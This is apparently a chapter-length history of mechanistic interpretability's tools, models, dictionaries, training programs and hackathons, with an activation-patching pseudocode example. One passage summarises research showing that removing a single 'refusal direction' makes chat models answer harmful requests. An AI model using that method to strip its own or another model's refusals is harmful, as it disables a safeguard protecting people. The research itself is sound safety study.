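*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained each network on two games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. Probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as probes trained on that game, so the networks seemed to use one representation for both games.

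The researchers also tried a version of the game with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of probe directions had a similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. After the researchers rotated one set to match the other, the similarity rose to 0.98. Rotating random sets the same way gives a similarity of only about 0.68, so the network seems to have learned the same structure for both games.

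*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) examines how the separate directions are related. It starts from the fact that squares and colors are distinct concepts, whereas a collection of linear probes treats "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" as unrelated.

People still draw different conclusions from the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the best-known case for internal world models, but repeats the warning that a nonlinear probe may itself be computing the board. Tapken (2024), presenting *Othello-GPT* to a university seminar in Heidelberg, said he leaned toward the view that language models simply use heuristics.

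### What newcomers learned to count as a good result

In IOI, a beginner knows what the model should output and has to find the parts responsible. Much of the skill is in choosing the comparison sentence. The version with three different names keeps the grammar and removes only the repetition. If the comparison changed the grammar too, patching would also pick out heads that handle grammar, and the beginner might mistake them for part of the circuit.

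A short program can calculate the true board after every move, so a beginner studying Othello-GPT can generate as many correct labels as they want. Choosing the right kind of label is harder. Li's team accurately labeled pieces as black or white, but the network used different categories. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the information in the wrong form.

After IOI, a good result often meant a small circuit with a named job for each part and a score for how much of the task it explained. Miller and colleagues discuss later circuits for completing Python documentation, comparing numbers and recalling which sport an athlete plays. Researchers also wrote programs to find circuits automatically, and scored some of these programs by how closely their circuits matched ones people had found by hand. Wang and colleagues reported their circuit's failures on completeness,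 but a single faithfulness percentage is much easier to adopt than a search for combinations of heads that expose such failures.

Work on Othello-GPT encouraged a different standard, in which a researcher reads a feature with a simple probe and then edits the feature to show that the model uses it. Baldwin (2024) repeated both steps in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a report for a University of Chicago program. Wong (2025) trained a smaller version on a 6 × 6 board and described the work on a personal blog. Probing and editing together are a stricter test than probing alone, but they may not show how the model computes the feature.

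The project may also have given newcomers an unrealistic idea of how fast research goes. Nanda called the weekend "shockingly successful", but he already had years of experience, and Li's team had released its model, data and code. He had tried his edits on only a few examples and considered them the weakest part of the work, which is why the later benchmark of 1,000 cases mattered.

Nanda also saw a way to combine the two approaches. Researchers studying IOI had to follow the computation from the words to the answer, because they had no reliable way to interpret the steps in between. In the Othello model, a probe can read the board state partway through the computation. Researchers can then study separately how the network gets from the moves to the board and how it gets from the board to its prediction.

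## Open-source libraries and models released for study

Nanda could finish his Othello project in a weekend partly because he already had his own library, TransformerLens, for recording and editing a network's internal activations. At the start of 2022, most beginners had to write that code themselves.

### What an interpretability library does

An interpretability library loads a model and names each point in its computation, so the user can record or change the numbers there during a run. To change them, the user writes a hook, a short function that the library calls at the chosen point.

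This pseudocode patches one of the name mover heads from the IOI circuit, which copy the right name into the prediction:

```
model = load("gpt2-small")

original = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
other    = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

# Run 1: save every activation on the other sentence
saved = run_with_cache(model, other)

# Run 2: replace one head's output on the original sentence
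def swap(output):
    output[last_word] = saved["layer 9, head 9"][last_word]
    return output

scores = run_with_hooks(model, original, at="layer 9, head 9", hook=swap)
print(scores["Mary"] - scores["John"])
```

The sentences differ by one word, which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". The second run therefore uses the output the head gave at the final word when the answer was "John". If the head matters, the model's preference for "Mary" should shrink. To test all 144 heads, the researcher repeats the second run for each head, reusing the saved activations.

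Real code is only slightly longer. `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` are actual TransformerLens functions, and both work the same way in its latest major version as in the previous one.

### TransformerLens

Nanda wrote TransformerLens, first called EasyTransformer, after he left Anthropic and tried to do research independently. He says in its documentation that he was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was plenty of good software for using or training models but very little for examining them. He based the library's core features on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool.

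According to the TransformerLens *Getting Started* page, Nanda built the library around a single transformer that could imitate many slightly different models, so an experiment written for one would work on another as soon as the user changed the model's name. This made the code hard to read, and the page advises people to start with a simpler version of GPT-2 that Nanda wrote for teaching.

The documentation lists research that used the library, including the modular addition and group papers, Nanda's work on Othello-GPT, and a program that finds circuits automatically. In 2025, a commenter on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The count is a measure of how widely the library had spread, but a repository can contain anything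 from the code for a published paper to an abandoned exercise.

For most of this time, TransformerLens had one maintainer at a time. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with no research background, took over part-time in April 2024. His *TransformerLens 2.0* reports that about 30 contributions from around 20 people were merged in his first month, many of which had been waiting for some time. He also spoke to about a dozen users, and one of their most common complaints was that the library didn't support the model they wanted.

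The single-transformer design caused this problem because someone had to rewrite each new type of model to fit the library, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. In 2025 Meyer asked on Manifund for $10,000 to spend two months on a replacement, plus $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. He estimated that $30,000 would keep the library, which hundreds of projects relied on, going for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that he apply, paid for two months and disclosed that his own projects would benefit.

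The replacement, TransformerLens 3.0, came out in April 2026 under a new maintainer. The library now keeps the original model, as published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and attaches hooks to it through an adapter (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Each adapter covers every model with the same architecture. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, while 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The number of architectures is the better measure of progress, since many of the 9,000 models are variants of one another.

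Support for large models remains weak. The old loader could split a model across several GPUs, but the new one launched without this feature. Larson planned to work out a replacement within three months.

### Reaching models too large to run

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns about 25%. Much better open models had come out by then. They suspected that engineering difficulty was part of the reason, though they were also presenting a tool to solve that problem.

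The open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 810 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs just to hold them. Experiments on the model also have to work with the software that splits it between machines.

A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with the nnsight library, which records the code as a graph of operations instead of running it immediately. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University, already has the model loaded. It inserts the operations into a run of the model and sends back only the results the researcher asked for.

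The graph lets people share a model. Garcon let researchers run any code inside a model, so each needed a separate copy for safety. NDIF accepts only graphs and never changes the model permanently, so many users can share one copy. In one example, setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value made it continue "The truth is the" with words such as "lie". This takes three lines in nnsight, and adding `remote=True` to one of them sends the job to NDIF.

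The service doesn't save time on small models. Communication with the server adds a roughly constant delay, and in the researchers' tests remote runs were faster only for models with at least 3 billion parameters. They also compared four libraries on the same machine by patching 32 IOI sentences. On Llama 3.1 8B, the patching took about a third of a second in all four. Loading the model took 21 seconds in TransformerLens and 4.5 to 6 in the others, probably because TransformerLens was converting the weights to its own format. People could therefore choose a library mainly for its convenience and the models it supported.

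The US National Science Foundation is funding NDIF through a $9 million grant to Northeastern. By early 2026, NDIF was offering free remote access to large models. It can't provide access to closed models such as Claude unless the companies that own them agree to take part.

pyvene, a library from Stanford, suits experiments with many interventions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe an intervention as a short list of settings, such as the layer, the component and the kind of change, which others can download and reuse. It also works on recurrent networks, which run the same component repeatedly and so confuse libraries that call a hook every time. With about 20 lines of pyvene, the team reproduced the main result of ROME, the 2022 study that traced where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

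Their other example shows why it helps to have several methods in one library. The team gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Sarah walked because" and looked for where it represented gender. Probes read the gender with 100% accuracy from almost every part of the model the team tested, but swapping activations changed "she" to "he" in far fewer places. Someone using only probes would have greatly overestimated how much of the model mattered.

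### The models people studied

GPT-2 Small became the field's standard model to study, partly because it took little compute to run and its IOI circuit was well known. The introductory examples in both TransformerLens and pyvene also load GPT-2, which reinforced this choice. OpenAI had not released the model for this purpose, and it published neither the training data nor checkpoints from training, so researchers could not observe how GPT-2's circuits formed.

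Nanda trained a set of toy language models and released them through TransformerLens. They have only a few layers, and some have no MLPs, like the models in Anthropic's 2021 paper. At that size, a researcher can hope to follow an entire computation. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found a circuit for completing Python documentation in a four-layer model from the set, and other researchers later used the circuit as a test case. But the toy-model problems on Nanda's list attracted no recorded work, so access to suitable models was evidently not enough to get researchers to take them up.

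EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia in 2023 to fill the gap left by GPT-2. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on public data in the same order and published 154 checkpoints, or saved copies, from each training run. Researchers can repeat the patching experiment above on successive checkpoints to find out when a head begins to matter, or on models of different sizes to see whether they develop similar heads. Researchers using GPT-2 would have had to train their own models to study these questions.

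### Released dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) created a new need for sharing because a separate one has to be trained for each place in each model. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. SAELens, a library by Joseph Bloom, made SAEs easier to train and took over the SAE code that TransformerLens dropped in version 2.0, but training still took a lot of compute.

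Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Gemma Scope* at three places in every layer of two of Google's small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They also trained a few for the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 including versions that allow more or fewer latents to be active at once.

The work used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, and would have taken over a decade on a single A100, a common data-center GPU. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. At one place in the 9B model, each token produces about 3,600 of these numbers. At four bytes each, the numbers for 8 billion tokens fill around 100 tebibytes, and that model alone had 126 such places. Even so, the team calculated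 that storing the activations for up to 100 days would usually cost at most a tenth as much as computing them again.

| Suite | Released | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer, plus a few layers of the 27B model |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Every layer, in both base and chat versions |

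He, Shu and colleagues (2024), mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained 256 dictionaries for *Llama Scope*, with two sizes for each of four places in each of 32 layers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained much larger dictionaries, with up to 34 million latents at Anthropic and 16 million at OpenAI. But each company had covered only one layer of a private model, so outsiders couldn't use the results to follow a computation from layer to layer.

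Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters for the third suite. The company credits its own original Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations, identifying secrets that a model knows, and training safer models. No student could have paid for such a suite. By 2025, Nanda was telling beginners that they needed to know how to use an SAE in code, but not how to train one.

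Neuronpedia, a website run by the nonprofit Decode Research, lets people look at the dictionaries without writing code. On its *Gemma-3-27B* page, visitors can browse latents, preview what each one responds to and search written explanations of them. The site also has a tool for steering, which means turning a latent up or down to see how the model's answers change. In Google DeepMind's demonstration, Gemma normally answers that it has no feelings or personal preferences, but with its "pirate" latents turned up, it answers that its favorite activity is plundering for treasure.

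In May 2025 Anthropic released its circuit-tracing code, which draws a graph of how latents influenced one another in producing a particular output. It relies on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input. Neuronpedia provided an interface for exploring the graphs, and its menu in 2026 still includes a circuit tracer. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that suite's transcoders for this kind of work, but warns that the computation required can grow very large. The suite's transcoders that span several layers, a type Anthropic had used, cover only the two smallest sizes of Gemma 3.

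### What sharing cost the field

Shared dictionaries let researchers refer to the same latents. Two people who mention latent 50705 in layer 53 of the Gemma 3 27B chat model can both look it up. If they had trained their own SAEs, the same number would refer to different latents, and they would first have to work out whether they had found the same one. For this reason, He et al. hoped that open suites would become a "common language".

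Researchers also inherit any flaws in a shared tool. Google DeepMind says it trained the second suite with a technique that fixes certain problems people had found in the first. Two studies that used the first suite's dictionaries could have agreed because both had the same problem, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Changes to a library's defaults can also complicate replication. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights when loading it to make the internals easier to analyze. Version 3.0 doesn't change the weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Someone who repeats an old experiment without that setting may get different activations from the same model and mistake the difference for a failed replication.

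The larger drawback is that people study whatever the tools support. In September 2025, Nanda suggested Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the default, but none of the three suites covers it. A researcher who needed dictionaries for every layer could use an older or weaker model that had them, or spend time and money training new dictionaries. Most students would have had to use the older or weaker model. It is hard to say how much this narrowed the field's research, because small models were also cheaper and better understood, and many people would have picked them anyway.

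Teaching material adds to the concentration. ARENA, the coding course, teaches with TransformerLens, and ARENA's creator, Callum McDougall, called the library invaluable to the course. ARENA was also due to replace the original Gemma Scope with Gemma Scope 2, so its next students would begin on Gemma 3. Some researchers had also moved to Gemma Scope 2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (May 2026) already introduces it in the background section alongside the basic theory of SAEs. Researchers also still used GPT-2 Small.

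Adding software support for new models is getting easier. Larson is building a tool that has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draft the adapter for a new architecture. Training dictionaries still takes a great deal of computing power, and Google DeepMind had already made basic research on SAEs a lower priority when it released its second suite. If no one pays for another suite, researchers may be able to load almost any new model in TransformerLens but have ready-made dictionaries only for older ones.

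## Training programs and mentorship

Supervision is harder to scale than software because an experienced researcher can supervise only a few beginners. Training programs arrange this supervision and often cover newcomers' expenses during the program, such as housing and office space. MATS has published enough about its winter 2023-24 cohort for readers to follow scholars from application to their next job.

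### Getting into MATS

MATS accepted 63 of its 429 applicants (15%) that winter. Applicants chose particular mentors, and acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor, according to Rocket and colleagues. MATS said it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because a scholar who didn't suit the mentor would use up time the mentor could have spent on research.

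Nanda relied on his ten-hour research task for his stream (the group working under one mentor), and he set similar tasks for later cohorts. In *My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 Application*, a successful applicant from December 2025 says their project was far too complicated. They wish they had spent two hours on each of four ideas and continued with whichever looked most promising.

Most scholars went straight from acceptance to research, but Nanda's scholars first had to get through an online training phase. It ran from November 20 to December 22, 2023, and 10 of its 30 participants reached the research phase.

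For the first three weeks, trainees watched Nanda do research live and attended his lectures on the core techniques and on sparse autoencoders. They read papers in groups, including the 2021 paper on transformer circuits and the one on indirect object identification, and debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. They also wrote a lot of code in pairs. In the last two weeks, each pair did a short research project, and Nanda chose which pairs to accept mainly on the results. Those pairs continued the same projects in Berkeley, so they started the main program with a partner and some early findings.

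Two-thirds of MATS trainees did not advance past the training phase. MATS arranged $4,800 each for 24 participants, but another 15 took part without pay because there wasn't enough funding. Jay Bailey, who made the spreadsheet of Nanda's open problems, was not selected after an earlier training phase, but said it still helped him decide whether he wanted to work on interpretability. MATS chose which testimonials to print, so his may not be typical.

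### Ten weeks in Berkeley

The research phase ran from January 8 to March 15, 2024. Scholars lived and worked at a converted inn in Berkeley and received $30 an hour. MATS had lowered the rate from $40, which let it accept about 18 more people.

Mentors met their scholars at least once a week. Scholars reported a median of two hours of communication with their mentor each week, or about 20 hours over the program, and an average of three hours a week. Some mentors read updates daily and helped write the paper. One scholar with a remote mentor did the project mostly alone, with one meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week toward the end.

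MATS also had research managers on staff who checked in with scholars weekly about progress and obstacles and could report back to the mentor. They helped with plans, grant applications and disagreements within teams. Scholars estimated that this support gave them a median of 10 extra productive hours over the ten weeks, and mentors estimated 4 for themselves.

Halfway through the program, every scholar wrote a research plan that described a risk from AI, how their research might reduce it, and what they would do next. Many reused parts of the plan in grant applications. At the end, they gave ten-minute talks to their peers and local researchers. On a 10-point scale, scholars rated their technical skills on average about 1.5 points higher than at the start, and their ability to choose and adjust a research direction about 1.4 points higher.

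Two influential papers began in Nanda's stream that winter. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace how an MLP's inputs lead to its outputs. Anthropic later built on this approach in its circuit-tracing work.

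### The extension and the next job

The ten-week research phase leaves little time to finish a paper. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied for a four-month extension after it. MATS considered mentors' endorsements, the grades on research plans, and whether scholars had found outside funding. The accepted scholars worked in London, in Berkeley or remotely, and saw their mentors less often than during the research phase.

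About five months after the extension ended, MATS followed up with 18 of the 36. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three people had no paid work, which MATS attributed partly to how it had prepared them. A third of the 18 were independent researchers, and 22% were pursuing PhDs. One scholar had co-founded Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

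About three-quarters had published something, though that could mean a blog post or code. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is less clear. The report's main text puts it at 57% of all scholars, while its summary puts it at 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of the total.

Most scholars had hoped to join a leading AI lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a lab, but not in safety. During the program, mentors had judged that 23 of 56 scholars could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one. The follow-up covered too few people and came slightly too early to settle whether the mentors were wrong, but it suggests that they overestimated the number of positions or underestimated how much experience the labs required. Scholars worried about job listings that specified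 three to five years of engineering experience.

Nanda's own stream did better over a longer period. By August 2025, he had mentored about 50 junior researchers and counted seven former scholars doing interpretability research at leading labs. He selected his scholars unusually carefully, so their results are a poor guide to what other streams could expect.

### ARENA and other formats

People who couldn't yet write the code for a MATS application could take a course first. Redwood Research ran MLAB, a three-week bootcamp where participants learned machine learning by building models, twice in 2022. That winter it ran a more ambitious program, REMIX, which brought a large group to Berkeley to explain behaviors of small models, much as Redwood's researchers had explained indirect object identification.

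ARENA continued the bootcamp format in London. Its autumn 2025 course lasted five weeks:

1. Neural network basics (optional)
2. Transformers and mechanistic interpretability
3. Reinforcement learning, including RLHF
4. Evaluations of language models
5. A project of the participant's choice

In the interpretability week, participants work through many of the field's standard topics, including induction heads, indirect object identification, superposition, probes and sparse autoencoders. They program in pairs, and teaching assistants help when they get stuck.

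ARENA reports that the 27 people who took that course rated their interpretability skills at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 6.1 afterward. Their confidence in identifying a circuit rose from 4.2 to 7.9. They estimated that learning the week's material equally well on their own would have taken three and a half weeks. Self-ratings are a weak test of skill. ARENA notes that participants often realized only during the course how little they had known at the start, which would make their initial ratings too high and the measured gain too small. However, the circuit question covered something they had just practiced, so their answers are little evidence that they could find a circuit nobody had described.

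ARENA's summer 2026 course had 571 applicants, about twice as many as the previous autumn's, and 26 people finished it. Six of them had full-time safety jobs lined up by the end, but all six had secured these before the course began, so at least some people used ARENA to prepare for a job they already had. Two others said that their weeks at the London office had led directly to an application that was still in progress. ARENA says alumni of earlier courses have gone on to MATS and to jobs at safety organizations, but its announcement doesn't make clear how many would have done so without the course.

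Other programs put participants on research projects, with different amounts of time and supervision:

| Program | Length | Pay | Supervision | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 3 weeks | Expenses | Teaching assistants | Coding exercises |
| REMIX | About a month or more | Wages and expenses | Redwood researchers | An explanation of one model behavior |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | Expenses | Teaching assistants | Exercises and a short project |
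| MATS | 10 weeks, often with an extension | Stipend and housing | A mentor, at least weekly | A research project, often a paper |
| LASR Labs | About 3 months | Stipend | A supervisor for each small team | A paper |
| AI Safety Camp | About 3 months, part-time | Usually none | A project leader | A team project |
| SPAR | About 3 months, part-time | Usually none | A mentor, remotely | A report or paper |
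| Anthropic Fellows | 4 to 6 months | Stipend and computing budget | Anthropic researchers | A paper |

Part-time remote programs suit people who can't leave a job or a degree, but unpaid projects are easier to abandon. EleutherAI expected about 100 applications for a summer program that covered interpretability and other topics, but it received more than 500 and accepted 142 people. Two of the 12 projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end, which the organizers thought was surprisingly good. Each project started with about 12 people, so the program could admit far more applicants per project leader than MATS could per mentor.

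### What the alumni surveys can show

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni. The share of all alumni who worked or interned on alignment or control could therefore be anywhere from about 22%, if none of the others did, to about 76%, if all of them did. People with good news are more likely to answer a survey about their careers, so the true share may well be below the 49% found among respondents.

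When advertising its ninth program, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. This is close to the survey's figure of 78%, which includes independent researchers. MATS had also said it would look up where each former scholar worked. If the 80% comes from that search, missing survey replies don't affect it, but it still depends on what MATS counts as safety or security.

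MATS analyzed 106 of the 123 replies to a 2025 survey. About 64% of these respondents had published something since the program, and about a third had a paper at a top conference. The employer figures are probably wrong, because they place nearly everyone at both an AI safety organization and a leading lab. That includes all four respondents from the winter 2023-24 extension, a group in which MATS had recently found no clear lab successes.

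The analysis's summary of how MATS helped participants also doesn't match its own counts. The summary puts professional connections and a stronger resume ahead of skills, but 32 people credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume and 24 connections.

It is part of a larger analysis of MATS selection, published online in May 2026, which also gives the figure of about 2,200 applicants for 120 offers that year. The analysis, MATS (2026), names no author or publisher and isn't on the program's website. Whoever wrote it had access to application records and mentors' private ratings and was advising on the next round of selection, so they probably worked with MATS. Its numbers are useful, but its mistakes are a good reason not to treat it as an official report. The number of places, at least, matches MATS's *Summer 2026*, a page on the program's website.

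### The missing comparison group

Even a complete survey couldn't show what alumni would have achieved without MATS. The program picks people who already look likely to succeed, and more than a third of the winter cohort expected that they would otherwise have been doing alignment research. Applicants are also unusually persistent. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2026 applicants had applied before. Someone who applies two or three times would probably keep trying to enter the field after another rejection.

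MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives publication rates for 51 people from the winter 2023-24 cohort. Of those who stayed for the extension after the research phase, 76% had published, compared with 54% of those who left. The extra months surely helped some people finish papers. But MATS had admitted people to the extension partly because their mentors and funders thought their projects were promising, and those projects were more likely to produce papers anyway.

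A fairer test of MATS's effect would compare the last applicants it accepted with the first it turned down. MATS waitlisted about 63 applicants in 2026 and could follow them for this comparison. Some of them will have joined other programs, so the comparison would understate the effect of having a mentor at all.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the MATS admission cutoff would be more informative because selection is so imprecise. In three cohorts, application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants (the analysis summarizes this as "at most" about 25%, which the 34% figure contradicts). If MATS can't reliably predict who will do well, applicants on either side of the cutoff should be fairly similar.

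In the winter of 2023-24, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score on the programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Over three later cohorts, higher scores made admission more likely but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings during the program. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight. However, the ratings cover only people who were admitted, few of whom had low scores, so programming ability could still matter a great deal among all applicants.

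### Why mentors limit growth

MATS has said it is limited by mentors' time. By 2025, Nanda was taking about eight scholars at a time, who worked in pairs, and he met each pair for an hour and a half a week. These meetings took about six hours a week, on top of reading drafts, answering messages and running a research team at Google DeepMind.

Willing mentors were easier to find than this suggests. For winter 2024-25, 87 researchers applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS planned to accept only 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10. It accepted seven of the 24 applicants in interpretability, partly because it wanted a range of research areas. Across all topics, it ended up with 77 scholars because some first-choice mentors took fewer than they were offered, and MATS couldn't add other mentors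 and scholars quickly enough.

The shortage was therefore of mentors whom MATS's advisers trusted and of money to support their scholars. In the winter of 2023-24, MATS couldn't afford to give most mentors as many scholars as they wanted. More money would have helped immediately, but experienced supervisors take years to train.

MATS has grown mainly by adding mentors. It had 23 in the winter of 2023-24, or about one for every three scholars. For summer 2026 it planned for 100 mentors and 120 participants, although some mentors work together in research groups. MATS also announced, with its first autumn cohort, that it is moving to three programs a year.

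The program also helps some of its mentors take on more people. One mentor from the winter cohort, who planned to take two or three interns that summer, thought that without MATS they might have felt ready for only one or two. They estimated that the experience had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months.

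## Hackathons, online forums, chat groups and workshops

Hackathons let people without a place in a training program try research for a weekend. Apart Research, an AI safety organization that works mostly online, held its first interpretability hackathon in November 2022.

### How the weekend worked

Teams of up to six met online or at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta for an interpretability research hackathon. Nanda opened the event with a 90-minute talk on using his software library. According to the announcement, *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, teams could start work at 7:30 on Friday evening and had to submit a PDF report by 2:00 on Sunday afternoon. Participants in the previous hackathon had worked an average of 17 hours. The organizers provided starter code and project ideas, and welcomed people who couldn't program.

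The participants then rated each other's work on its relevance to safety, contribution to interpretability, novelty, generality and reproducibility. Safety counted double. They had to rate five assigned projects before they could pick others, to avoid selective judging, according to the event's web page (Alignment Jam, 2022). Nanda and Apart's Esben Kran made the final choice and gave out $2,200 in prizes.

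About 70 of the 147 people who signed up for the interpretability hackathon submitted a total of 25 entries. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* reports that participants' average estimate of their chance of working on interpretability was 60% afterward, up from 52.5%. Only 28 people answered the survey, and many of them were evidently already considering the field.

Winners also got detailed comments from Nanda. Alex Foote had written a program that takes a text that strongly activates a neuron, cuts it to the shortest version that still does so, and swaps in similar words to see which words matter. Nanda loved the idea but pointed out a mistake. A model like GPT-2 reads from left to right, so changing words after the neuron's strongest activation can't affect that activation. Foote received this correction within four days of the event.

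### The neuron that predicts "an"

Joseph Miller, a research engineer, and Clement Neo, a third-year undergraduate, won the second interpretability hackathon in January 2023 with *We Discovered An Neuron*, which they submitted a minute and a half before the deadline. The project investigated how GPT-2 predicts "an" instead of "a" when the choice depends on a word it hasn't generated yet.

They took a while to find a prompt on which the model chose "an". They gave up on GPT-2 Small and switched to GPT-2 Large. It gave "an" a probability of 64% when the prompt was a sentence about picking a pear followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". Changing "apple" to "lemon" made it prefer "a".

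Miller and Neo patched activations from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt and measured how much of the original preference for "an" returned. Patching the output of the layer 31 MLP recovered 49% of it. They then patched that layer's neurons one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing useful on this prompt.

Nanda was surprised that patching worked on single neurons. He found the patching experiment convincing but considered the rest of the evidence weaker. Miller and Neo had flipped the sign of the neuron's activation and called this ablation, which normally means setting the activation to zero. He also suggested checking directly which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

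Their longer write-up, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, includes a check of this kind. The neuron's output weights closely match the vector for "an", so it raises that token's score almost directly when active. Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text and found that the more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was "an".

They then searched for other neurons that matched a single token. Their first candidate, for "though", also predicted "however", but a stricter search found five neuron-token pairs with strong correlations. They still couldn't explain how the model determines that "apple" needs "an", because they had mostly ignored the attention heads that bring this information to the neuron.

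Neo took up that question with two academics in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024). They called such units "next-token neurons" and looked for the attention heads that activate them. One head activated the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". They had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then tested whether it could predict the head's activity on new prompts from the description alone. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5. A few heads had clear roles, but most of the descriptions can't have helped much with prediction.

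### How many entries led to further research?

At least two of the four winning entries from November 2022 also led to papers. Foote and others developed his program into *N2G* (2023), which automatically draws a graph of the contexts that activate a neuron. Another team studied ROME, a method for editing facts in a model. After they changed the Louvre's location to Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The original ROME paper's tests had missed this problem. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, a member of that team, later led *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced a more sensitive benchmark.

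With the "an" neuron, that makes at least three of the eight winners from the first two events. There is no full record of what happened to the other 32 entries. On the January event's page (Alignment Jam, 2023), five of the 15 teams appear to have said they wanted to work toward publication, eight said maybe, and two said no.

Apart later added support for promising teams after the hackathons. They can spend four to six weeks in its Studio turning an idea into a proposal, then four to six months in its Fellowship writing a paper. By November 2025, Apart had run 45 hackathons on all areas of AI safety, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports. Its 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications, or about one for every 22 hackathon reports, though some of those publications may not have started at a hackathon.

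These figures come from a fundraising post, which also features Apart's best success stories. One is about Philip Quirke, who had been an IT professional with no AI experience. He studied how transformers add numbers, and went on to write five papers and lead research at an AI company.

Apart estimates that a hackathon for more than 300 people costs $12,500, or about $40 per person, compared with $5,000 to support one fellow. It also runs hackathons with partners, and in November 2024 participants used tools from Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Apart Hackathon* (2024) tested whether sparse autoencoder latents could help detect prompts designed to make a model misbehave, which two years earlier would have required a beginner to train the autoencoder first.

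### Publishing on the forums

Miller and Neo published their write-up on LessWrong, where anyone can open an account and post without a degree or a reviewer's approval. Readers vote on posts and discuss them in public comments. The Alignment Forum is more selective about who can post, but it shares much of its content and many readers with LessWrong.

The results of the first interpretability hackathon appeared on LessWrong four days after it ended, while a conference paper usually takes months to get through review. Comments could also improve a post. One reader asked Miller and Neo why the neuron seemed to account for so little of its layer's effect. They realized they hadn't explained the scales on their graphs, which measured different things, and added a clarification.

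Some popular posts didn't get this kind of scrutiny. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page lists a solution to an interpretability puzzle with 119 points and one comment, and the November hackathon results have 81 points and no comments. A high score could get a newcomer noticed by mentors and employers, but it didn't mean anyone had checked the work.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, posted two puzzles in 2023. He thought researchers usually tested their methods on problems they had chosen because the methods would work. In each puzzle, readers had to work out the rule he had used to label a network's training data. According to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, although for one they explained how the network worked and argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it. At their request, Casper and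 Neel Nanda donated the $1,500 prize to charity.

### Chat groups

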